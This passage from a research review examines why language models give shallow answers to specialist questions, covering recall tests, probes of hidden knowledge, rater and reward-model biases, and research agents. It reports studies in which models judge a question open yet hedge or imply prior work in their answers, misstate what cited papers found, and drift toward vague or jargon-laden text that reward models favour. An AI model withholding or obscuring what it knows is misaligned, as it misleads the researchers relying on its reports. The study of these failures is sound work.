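All the WikiProfile facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the "rare" facts, which come from pages with few visitors, are far more prominent than a calibration frequency in a paper's methods section. Each fact also links two named things, whereas specialists need to know the conditions under which a finding holds, its exceptions, and the reasons for doubting it. The 95–98% figure is therefore only weak evidence about whether a model has stored VITAL participants' starting vitamin D levels, and no evidence about whether it would use them to explain the result.

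Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, came closer to the research literature by testing OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is all public, so they could count how often each name or concept appeared in the web pages and academic papers the models had learned from. On four-option questions about names and concepts that appeared exactly once, the 7-billion-parameter model got 54% right and the 32-billion one 68%, compared with 25% for guessing. A classifier using the smaller model's internal activity scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect answers, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that the model had the facts but couldn't express them.

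The gap between 84% and 54% probably exaggerates this. The two scores measure different things, and the classifier could succeed partly by detecting that the model was unsure. Multiple-choice questions also test whether a model can recognise an answer, not whether it can produce one. Still, the results show that a single appearance in the training data is often enough to leave a usable trace, even in models much smaller than the best current ones.

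Exact numbers from specialist papers seem much harder for models to recall. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a memory check on Claude Opus 4.7, which reported recalling 14 of 180 papers. The researchers asked for each paper's main effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. None of the values the model recalled was within 0.2 of the published one, a generous margin given that researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. The check didn't give the model a passage to complete, so the model may have lacked the numbers or only failed to retrieve them.

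*Priced Guidance* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 849 famous AI papers, the top picks from a daily list on the developer site Hugging Face. The model was given only the titles and asked for each paper's problem, method and findings. It did well on papers listed up to November 2025, but its recall fell sharply for later ones. If Opus 5 had been guessing from the titles, which can reveal a lot, it should have done about as well on the newer papers. The obvious explanation for the drop is that it lacked knowledge of them.

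None of these tests measures whether a model knows that sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 little-known facts with two conflicting accounts, each backed by an authoritative source. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They asked 32 models about these facts without search. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, gave only one for 45.3%, and failed outright on 2.4%.

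An answer that gives only one of two accounts of a fact is shallow in a way that matters to specialists, but the cause isn't obvious. Models gave both accounts more often when more documents in a large sample of web text supported the less common one, which suggests weak storage or recall. But the question about Mother Teresa is worded "What birth date was reported", which sounds like a request for one date, so a model could have stored both and given only the likelier one. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points, so it must have already stored many of the second accounts. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts. Few of the facts are scientific, and the largest group (39%) concerns news and public information.

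### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Researchers can also look for stored knowledge inside a model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. It takes every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and measures how often the correct one scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words. An internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. The model has *hidden knowledge* when an internal score ranks answers better than any external score.

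Their example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The team compared each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranked above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, for a score of 3/8. The score rose to 5/8 when the team asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by its probability of saying yes. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, for 8/8.

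Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external one in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

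The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and researchers have since disputed how much of this kind of knowledge is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered yes every time, though half were invalid. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, compared with 89% for the model's own output probabilities. Just moving the cut-off between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking shrank to less than one percentage point.

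A constant bias towards answering yes cannot explain the 40% gap, because Gekhman and colleagues compared answers with one another instead of using a cut-off. The tiny advantage at 8 billion parameters is a stronger objection to their result, because their models were about that size. However, Villuri and colleagues used synthetic logic problems, in which a model has to check an inference, and this is a different task from recalling the maker of a bus. Hidden knowledge is probably real, but the 40% figure can't be assumed to apply to current models or to research questions.

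For someone who wants a deeper answer, it matters more whether the model can recall the facts it has stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning lets models recall simple facts they would otherwise almost never produce. But when a model invented facts during its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not reason in the best way for recall by default, and that further training can improve this. Better training may therefore help models recall some of the facts they now miss, without any new data.

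### Known, and left out

Testing the third possibility requires a different kind of experiment, because the researcher has to show that the model could have said what it left out. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) does this by asking models 40 research questions, each in two ways. The questions come from highly rated papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models' training, and he kept them out of the models' searches. As far as the reviewers knew, each question was still open when its paper was submitted.

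In the ordinary version, the prompt describes someone who is about to start a research project and wants to know whether anyone has already studied the question. In the forced version, the model gets the same retrieved papers in a fresh session and must answer yes or no and give a probability. Two AI models then label each ordinary answer. They label it "open" if it plainly says that nobody has studied the question and describes earlier work consistently with that, "studied" if it says someone has, and "hedged" if it falls anywhere in between.

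Zyskind calls the difference between the two versions the reporting gap:

> reporting gap = 100 × (share of forced answers that say "not studied" − share of ordinary answers labelled "open")

GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied and said so plainly in 8% of its ordinary answers. With 40 questions, that is 39 judgements and 3 plain answers, so the gap is 100 × (0.975 − 0.075) = 90 points. All six systems had a gap:

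| System | Judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Every one of these questions was open, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100% in the first column. Zyskind also used questions that published papers had answered, and altered versions that those papers had not answered. The six systems judged 89–99% of these correctly, with studied and open questions counting equally. When a question had already been studied and the model had the paper that answered it, the ordinary answer said so plainly 88–100% of the time, so the failure is specific to open questions.

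One of the 40 questions asks whether a model can predict what personal information someone will share from a few of their past decisions. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Its forced answer was no. The paper it relied on studied other privacy settings and used far more history for each person. Once Sol had the full text, it agreed that several key parts of the paper differed from the question.

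Closely related earlier work seems to prompt the hedging. Zyskind altered one or two core parts of a published question, such as the method or the outcome, and gave each model four related papers, including the one that had answered the original question. He then swapped that paper for one that shared only the topic. Hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for Astra, while the forced judgements hardly changed. The swap affected the Claude models much less, partly because models could recall the missing paper. It cut hedging by 47 percentage points when the model did not recall the paper and by 14 when it did.

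The ordinary answers also exaggerated what earlier papers had done. On the new-paper questions, three systems' answers described a cited paper as a near match 43 times, and an independent check found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When the same systems checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34, so the errors came as much from failing to weigh evidence as from failing to report it.

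Uncertainty can't explain most of the hedging. In a larger set of questions, the models put the chance of earlier work at 10% or less in 210 cases, but in 127 of those their ordinary answers still suggested that someone had answered some or all of the question. Uncertainty may explain some of the hedging, since a model that puts the chance at 30%, as Sol did for the privacy question, has some reason to be cautious. A human adviser might also describe an open question as mostly answered, and the study has no researchers' answers for comparison.

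A correct forced answer proves that a model can make the judgement, but not that it did so while writing the ordinary answer. To test a remedy, Zyskind told models to state their judgement first. The opening then agreed with the separate judgement 91% of the time, but plain reporting rose only from 52% to 63%, because the rest of the answer obscured the conclusion with descriptions of related work.

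Zyskind gave 22 models identical papers and found that the gap between what they judged correctly and what they reported grew with capability (correlation +0.81). Part of this correlation arises because some older models wrongly judged open questions to be already studied, so they had few correct judgements to leave unreported. Among the 16 current models, the correlation is +0.59 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.89). But the older models' errors don't explain why more capable models also said less often that a question was open (correlation −0.75).

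The remedy that worked best was to replace the model's own wording with a fixed template. The template gives the model's separate judgement first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper, and lists the other papers as related work. This raised Astra's rate of plain reporting from 8% to 95%. When all six systems had the same papers, the average rate rose from 52% to 92%. Fable reached only 82% because the template repeats any mistake in the model's judgement.

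It is less clear that these changes would help researchers. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue each project. The models almost never recommended dropping a project, but they recommended explaining what it would add to earlier work in 84% of cases after an unclear answer and 23% after a plain one. With the rebuilt answers, one pair of models gave this advice much less often overall (39%, down from 70%), while the other pair gave it almost as often as before (49%, down from 52%).

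The study is also small and narrow, with only 40 new-paper questions and nearly all its questions about machine learning. Two AI models labelled the answers. They agreed on 87% of answers overall, but on only 78% for the new-paper questions when Zyskind supplied the papers. A 90-point gap would remain even if many answers were mislabelled, but the 30-point gaps are less certain.

Models can also omit information because of what they are told about the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) cites work in which answers were less complete when the prompt described the user as a layperson rather than a physician. In the paper's own experiments, a stored preference for brief answers led models to leave safety information out of later answers to unrelated questions. Storing a preference does not change what a model learned in training, so the models still had the information they left out.

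### How much each can explain

Missing knowledge accounts for the smallest share of shallow answers when the subject is well known. If the best models store nearly everything in Wikipedia and can describe most prominent AI papers from the title alone, they have probably stored the main results of a trial as famous as VITAL. Missing knowledge accounts for a much larger share when the relevant work is newer than the training data, and it may account for a large share when the detail appears in one obscure paper. Nobody has run anything like the passage test on specialist literature, so that last estimate is a guess.

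Recall failure is common, but it would produce a specific answer with some facts missing. Suppose a good answer needs ten facts and the model recalls each as reliably as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recalled Wikipedia facts. It would miss about three without thinking and about one with thinking. For rare facts, at Gemini 3 Pro's rates, it would miss nearly four without thinking and just under two with it. The generic vitamin D answer contains hardly any checkable facts, and forgetting on this scale would not remove them all. More would be missing if models recall specialist details much less reliably than Wikipedia facts, as the effect sizes suggest.

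An answer with no specifics on a well-documented subject therefore looks more like omission, and pressures in training could well encourage it. This also fits the experience of the superconductivity experts, several of whom got better answers just by asking follow-up questions. The firmest evidence covers only one of the five properties of depth, a clear statement of what is unsettled. Omission accounts for nearly all of Astra's failure on that property, because its judgement was right 39 times out of 40. It accounts for less of Claude Opus 5.5's failure, because that model misjudged about a fifth of the questions.

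Failures to weigh evidence or link results fit less neatly into any of the three possibilities, because a model may know every relevant fact and never put them together. For example, the models that described cited papers wrongly could compare a paper with the question when that was the whole task, but did it badly while writing an answer. Separating the causes would require collecting shallow answers, listing what specialists find missing, and asking the model for each point directly. If the model still missed a point, researchers could give it the opening of the source passage, as Calderon and colleagues did. A test that asks increasingly specific questions about one subject would cover part of this procedure.

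## What in training favours general answers?

If a model can state a detail on request but leaves it out of an ordinary answer, training has probably made the general version more likely, since training sets the probabilities a model uses to choose its words. The cause could be the pretraining text, the people who rate answers, the reward models used in place of those people, or penalties for mistakes.

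### Common statements, rare details

In pretraining, a model gets its best score when the probabilities it gives to possible continuations match how often they occur, and it gets no extra credit for detail. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "Barack Obama was born in", which a model could correctly finish with the United States, Hawaii, or the Kapiolani Medical Center for Women & Children. Obama's name presumably appears near "United States" far more often than near the hospital's name, so a model may give the country even if it has stored the hospital. Cohen and colleagues assumed this difference in frequency without counting, though it is hard to doubt for Obama.

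They tested whether training could make models give more detailed answers. They arranged the correct answers to 3,000 questions in levels, from most to least informative, and trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to favour the top level. An answer at level j scored 1/√j, a refusal 0 and an error −1, so "the United States", at level 3, scored about 0.58, while the hospital scored 1. On separate test questions, Llama 3.1 8B's informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Asking the original model for its most informative answer raised the score only to 56.8. Because the training did not include the test questions, the model had probably already stored most of the extra detail.

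How often a model has seen a kind of sentence also depends on the text before it. Research papers are full of specific sentences, so a model continuing one will write specific sentences too. In Calderon and colleagues' passage test, models supplied obscure names once given the opening of the right Wikipedia article. A question typed into a chatbot probably looks more like the start of a health website than the start of a trial report. A general sentence such as "More research is needed to establish who benefits" also fits almost any trial, while a specific one such as "only 12.7% were below 50 nmol/L" fits only one. This account of how pretraining favours general answers is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from short factual questions.

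### Raters who like familiar text

Post-training could correct the tilt towards general answers, because people can reward a detailed answer. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to prefer the more familiar-sounding of two equally correct answers. The idea comes from psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge a statement truer if it is easy to process.

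The evidence comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under a base model (one that has had only pretraining). The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. They fitted the strength of this bias as α, where zero means no bias. It was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

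A short derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* shows what the bias does to a model trained on such ratings. Write p(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. Leaving out random noise, the reward for that answer is

> r(y) = true quality of y + α log p(y)

Training looks for new probabilities q(y) that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

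> the sum over all answers of q(y) × [ r(y) − β log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

where β sets the penalty for departing from the base model. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which requires r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging makes q(y) proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The biased part of the reward contributes exp(α log p(y)/β), which is just p(y) to the power α/β, so

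> q(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality of y / β )

Suppose a general and a specific answer are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Their quality terms cancel, so with no bias the trained model keeps the ratio of 3 to 1. If α is twice β, each probability is cubed, and the ratio becomes 0.216 to 0.008, or 27 to 1. In 28 answers drawn from these two, the specific one would appear about once instead of seven times.

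A better answer can overcome this, but it has to be better by β × log 27, or about 3.3β, just to tie, and the raters have to notice the difference. In Collins's test on gravitational waves, social scientists new to the subject scored the specialists' answers little higher than the astronomers'. If the people who rate chatbot answers are like those social scientists, many specialist answers will seem to them about as good as generic ones, and they will choose the more familiar answer.

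The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the team estimated α from probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word), so 0.57 cannot be put directly into the exponent. If we take the estimate at face value, and one of two equally correct answers is more predictable by 0.5 natural-log units per token, that answer gets a bonus of about 0.29. This multiplies its odds by about 17 if β is 0.1, but by less than 2 if β is 0.5.

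The team's main examples are also far from specialist research. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same pun about getting mugged each time. Asking for several responses with their probabilities raised the diversity of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, which means much of the variety had survived training. But more varied answers to a specialist question, such as one about vitamin D, could still all be shallow.

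### Reward models that prefer vague answers

Developers can't ask people about every answer a model writes during training, so they use reward models. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how closely these models follow human preferences in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites cancels any general effect of rewriting.

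The vagueness pairs come close to comparing breadth with depth. The prompt for one version asked for a high-level overview that touches on many aspects, and the prompt for the other asked for more depth on the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. The 100 questions used were scientific, mostly about research on language processing.

Four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored pairs of answers in which one version had exaggerated vagueness or jargon. On both, the models' choices differed from those of most of the three people who judged each pair more than 50% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. They chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so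 the models' choices on jargon carried almost no information about what people wanted.

In one example, the question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The human majority preferred an answer that described what certain neural models can do and how to adapt them. The reward model preferred a shallower answer that went through headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Even the better answer was shallow. In the passages the paper prints, it names two families of models but no study, dataset or result.

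The vagueness result has one weakness. Because the questions needed expertise, three of the paper's authors judged those pairs, and they almost certainly recognised which version was meant to be vague.

A reward model can learn a bias towards jargon because technical terms often accompany depth in real writing. In one of the paper's illustrations, a remark that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". Neither version gives the amount of exercise or the size of the effect. Similarly, "participants may start with different levels", from the generic vitamin D answer, could become "baseline serum 25-hydroxyvitamin D status may modify treatment response". The new wording sounds like a nutrition researcher's, but it still gives no value, trial or condition that a reader could check. A model rewarded for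 such sentences would learn to write shallow answers that seem expert to the readers least able to judge them.

For the jargon figures, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited the raters online and showed them ordinary chatbot questions, for which plain language is usually better. Researchers often prefer technical terms because they are more exact, so they might have agreed with the reward models more often.

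Some of the bias comes from the human choices used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The reward models seem to have amplified small preferences like this one. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the people who judged the rewritten pairs.

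Reward models can learn to favour vague answers less. When the team added training examples in which a vague answer loses, miscalibration on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The team did not train a chatbot with either version, so it is unknown how much vaguer the original reward models would make a chatbot's answers.

### What a mistake costs

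Vagueness has another advantage, in that a vague claim is hard to get wrong. Suppose a model can make a general claim that is right 98% of the time and worth 0.5, or a specific one that is right 80% of the time and worth 1. If each error costs λ, the average scores are

> general claim: 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02λ = 0.49 − 0.02λ
>
> specific claim: 0.80 × 1 − 0.20λ = 0.80 − 0.20λ

The specific claim pays only while 0.18λ is less than 0.31, so the penalty must stay below about 1.7. That limit changes quickly with the reliability of the specific claim:

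| How often the specific claim is right | Largest penalty at which it still pays |
|---|---|
| 95% | 15.3 |
| 90% | 5.1 |
| 80% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.3 |

Models recall rare facts least reliably, so training that penalises errors can lead them to omit the obscure conditions and exceptions a specialist wanted, even if they still include the famous results.

If the grader gives no credit for specificity, a true general claim scores the same as a true specific one. The general claim is more likely to be true, so it has the higher expected score whatever the penalty for errors, even zero. Many measures of factuality split an answer into separate claims and report the share that are true, so "born in the United States" and "born in Honolulu" each count as one true claim. Rewards based on automatically checkable answers similarly ignore detail in the rest of the response, because they mark only the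 final result, while rubrics used as rewards can give points for particular details. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that some question-answering tests do tell graders to favour specific answers, but it proposes making uncertain details more general. That is sensible when the model would otherwise invent a hazard ratio, though a specialist might prefer the model's best estimate with a warning.

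Experiments on small models show how rewarding accuracy can shorten answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 if a checking model could confirm every claim in it and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer was thin. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, five claims will all be right 77% of the time, and sixteen only 44%. Going from five claims to sixteen therefore lowers the expected score for accuracy by 0.33, but avoids a penalty of at most 0.2.

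The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions that need answers several paragraphs long. In one version of the training, the checker graded only the final answer, while in the other the model also had to summarise its reasoning for the checker. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Test and training | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
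|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, final answer only | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, with reasoning summary | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact, before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, final answer only | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact, with reasoning summary | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

On biographies, most of the original model's claims were fabricated, so cutting half of them lost little of value, and one version of the training left more correct claims than before. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose to about 30% of these questions. The LongFact results are more worrying because the model was already right about 90% of the time, and training removed between 6 and 10 true claims per answer along with about two false ones.

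*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a larger drop. Training cut the number of claims in biographies written by Mistral 7B from about 63 to about 10, while raising the share of correct claims from 29.6% to 76.6%. The fall in the number of claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers capped the length of the training answers to compare ways of choosing claims. Keeping claims at random under the same cap raised the share of correct claims to 53.4%.

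The best method kept the claims that a probe of the model's internal activity marked as true, instead of checking claims against a document. Claims that only the probe accepted were generally less detailed than claims that only the document check accepted. Training a model on its highest-confidence claims can therefore make its answers more general, even when they contain the same number of claims.

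A better reward can avoid some of this. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding only the share of true claims made answers much shorter. Also rewarding the number of true claims can lead a model to pad its answers with facts that are correct but don't address the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one early model's answer identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward has three parts: the share of claims that are true, a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of true claims, and a bonus if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Across six tests, training with this reward lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct claims per answer by 23%.

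Accuracy and detail can therefore improve together, at least from a weak starting point. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly rewards coverage of the relevant facts as well as truthfulness, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a reward with detail and relevance terms as a baseline. But counting true claims measures breadth more than depth, since it gives no credit for connecting those claims.

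A user who asks a model to leave out claims it is unsure of may not get a more accurate answer unless the model has been trained to follow that instruction. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Mistral 7B for biographies containing only information it was 90% confident in. Only 3.8% of the answers were at least 90% correct, compared with 5.5% without that instruction. They then trained the model on its own answers with the least confident claims removed, which raised the figure to 12.6%. When they asked for complete certainty, 23.6% of the trained model's answers were fully correct, compared with none of the original model's. The trained model became more accurate by leaving things out, although at a given level of accuracy it tended to include slightly more facts than the original. The result covers only one old model and one kind of question.

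### Does training narrow a model at all?

Two papers from September 2026 cast doubt on parts of this explanation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that training on example answers need not make a model's output less varied. They measure how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divide that by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

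Before this training, three of four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on opinion surveys. After training on roughly 3,000 real survey responses, all four were within 10% of the human level. On programming problems, two of the models were initially more varied than people, and training reduced their variety towards the human level. The paper also proves that any model that learns its examples well enough must come close to the human level. For example, if a model's average prediction loss on human answers is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, its rate of matching answers can differ from the human rate by at most √0.01, or 0.1.

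This refutes the idea that learning from examples must narrow a model. But a model that copies its examples faithfully will copy shallow ones too. If developers' example answers explain vitamin D to a general reader, adding more such answers will make the model better at writing for that reader. The result also does not rule out typicality bias, which acts through preferences. Skobelev and colleagues say that such effects persist however much preference data developers collect. They also cite earlier work in which preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to answers that followed instructions, so the narrowing may depend on the task.

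The other paper, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), tests whether a model that learns to write predictably also learns to reward predictable writing. It followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training, using very short stories. The trained models wrote more predictable stories than the base models. Average surprise per token, measured with a model from the other family, was 7–9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24–25% lower for Zephyr. But when the models judged which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point with training. The data make an increase of more than about 5 points unlikely, even for the pairs that differed most.

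That is evidence against a vicious circle in which predictable writers become judges who reward predictable writing. It doesn't test the human raters in HelpSteer, or reward models built for the purpose, and stories are a long way from research questions. Two other results in the paper are more awkward for the typicality account. Measured by the outside model, nearly all the loss of surprise came when the models learned from example answers, and preference training added nothing. (Each family's own final model did rate the stories as still more familiar after preference training.)

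The less predictable stories were also often worse. When Nik Khah and Bahreini compared eight pairs without knowing which was which, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. If the same holds for the answers in HelpSteer, part of α measures a reasonable preference for coherent text, since answers matched on correctness could still differ in coherence.

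### The missing experiment

Experiments support several links between training and general answers. Small models leave out details that they have probably stored, raters favour predictable text among equally correct answers, some reward models give higher scores to vague answers to research questions, and rewards for accuracy alone shorten answers. It is an inference that these pressures make GPT-6 or Claude give shallow answers to specialists, because most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the developers of the leading models don't publish enough about their rewards for outsiders to work out which pressures apply.

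The reward-model result is the most directly relevant because it compares a vague answer with a more specific one of similar length on a research topic. The typicality account has the neatest mathematics, but its evidence is further from specialist work. Zyskind found that plain statements that a question is open are less common in answers from more capable models. Either account could explain this, but so could something else, because he compared finished models that differ in much more than their rewards.

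For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one base model, one with Bharadwaj and colleagues' original reward model and the other with the corrected version. Specialists would then grade both copies' answers to the same questions without knowing which copy wrote which. A less expensive test could use OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model from each stage of training. Researchers would ask each of these models the vitamin D question and count the checkable claims and stated conditions in the answers. The counts would show at which stage the detail disappears, or whether the base model ever offered it.

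## Do search, longer research and better instructions make answers deeper?

Users can't retrain a model, but they can let it search, give it longer to work, or tell it more about what they want. A deep research agent searches and works for longer, and how it organises that work makes a large difference. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, compares two procedures on DeepResearch Bench II, a set of 132 research tasks. An older version of Meituan's LongCat model scored 33.1 when it searched and then wrote a report directly, and 48.7 when it planned, researched, wrote and edited in separate stages. Switching to a newer model added only 2.7 points. GPT-5.5 marked the reports using criteria drawn from articles by experts.

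### From question to report

Suppose a nutrition researcher asks an agent like Meituan's why vitamin D trials have mostly failed to confirm the observational studies. The agent starts with a plan. Three planners each search briefly and propose an outline, another agent merges the outlines, and a critic looks for gaps. In a recorded run on managing investments with AI, the critic found that the plan omitted a line of work called Deep Portfolio Theory, and a reviser added it. The finished plan lists questions and possible sources for each section.

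Separate agents then research and write the sections at the same time, without seeing one another's work. This saves time but makes it harder to link results. If one agent finds that few VITAL participants lacked vitamin D, the section on doses ought to take that into account, but a different agent is writing it. Editors of the assembled draft can remove overlaps and point out conflicts, but they use only facts already in the draft, and the plan is never revised.

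Each section's questions have to become search queries, and textbook vocabulary can make those queries too general. A search for "vitamin D trials versus observational studies" will mostly find general reviews. A specialist would also search for trial results by participants' starting vitamin D levels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent making this kind of mistake in *ScholarCatalyst*. They asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects, or could have, and tested whether AI systems could find those papers from the original research question. Given a question about AI agents that struggle to use past experience in complex situations, an agent running on GPT-4.1 drifted to general topics such as "transfer learning in reinforcement learning agents with memory" and found none of the four papers. Simply ranking the library's papers by similarity to the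 original question put three of them in the top 30.

Repeated searching did not help on average either. For questions about a project's central problem, the GPT-4.1 agent's top 20 contained 37% of the papers the researchers had credited, compared with 38% for a single search using the same engine. For narrower questions, the figures were 43% and 46%. The credited papers were no more similar to the questions than related papers the researchers had rejected, so search based on similarity cannot separate them. Kim and colleagues used older models because newer ones may have seen the finished projects in training. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that may have had this advantage, still found only about half of the papers.

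The search engine also has to suit the queries. *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave an open research agent, DR Tulu, three search engines over the same scientific papers. The agent found the right paper for 81% of short questions with an old method that matches words, but for only 63% and 49% with newer methods that use language models to match meaning. On open-ended questions, one of the newer methods did slightly better than the old one. The agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suited the older method. But keywords are a poor way to find evidence that specialists describe in other terms, such as the ultrasound results that the superconductivity systems missed.

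The agent must then choose among the papers it finds. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers. An agent doesn't need every paper an expert cites, since several may support the same point, but at that rate it will probably miss some evidence that no other paper provides. When an article is behind a paywall, an agent that can't open it has to rely on the abstract or on someone else's account. Hu and colleagues built their library entirely from free papers, so their test can't measure how much paywalls matter. NotebookLM's lead over the web-searching systems on superconductivity suggests that better sources can help.

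On the vitamin D question, an agent that read only abstracts could report the null result but miss its best explanation, the participants' starting vitamin D levels. The abstract of the main VITAL paper gives the hazard ratios but not those levels. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that a literature system did worse when it searched only abstracts, which often leave out a study's limitations or describe them too generally.

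The measured effects of reading more are small, though. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), replacing structured notes on each paper with its title and abstract lowered two quality scores by 0.10 and 0.07; the full system scored 4.28 on one of them. Letting Kim and colleagues' agent read beyond abstracts changed the share of papers it found by at most four percentage points. In *LiRA* (2025), adding an agent that took notes on each abstract tended to make literature reviews slightly worse, perhaps because the notes couldn't add any information to the abstract. These experiments concern finding papers and organising reviews, and an abstract may be enough to put VITAL in the right section of a survey without being enough to explain its result.

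An agent's notes can leave out important details from what it has read. If the note on VITAL says only "no reduction in cancer", the report will not mention that few participants had low vitamin D levels. Meituan's system reduces this risk by having the same agent research and write each section. Even with good notes, an agent may give each source a separate sentence, such as "VITAL found no benefit from daily doses. ViDA found no benefit from monthly doses." Both sentences are true, but a specialist would use them together to argue that the dosing schedule explains little of the lack of benefit. The NASA scientists had the same complaint about a model that discussed their papers in turn without connecting them.

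### What goes wrong in finished reports

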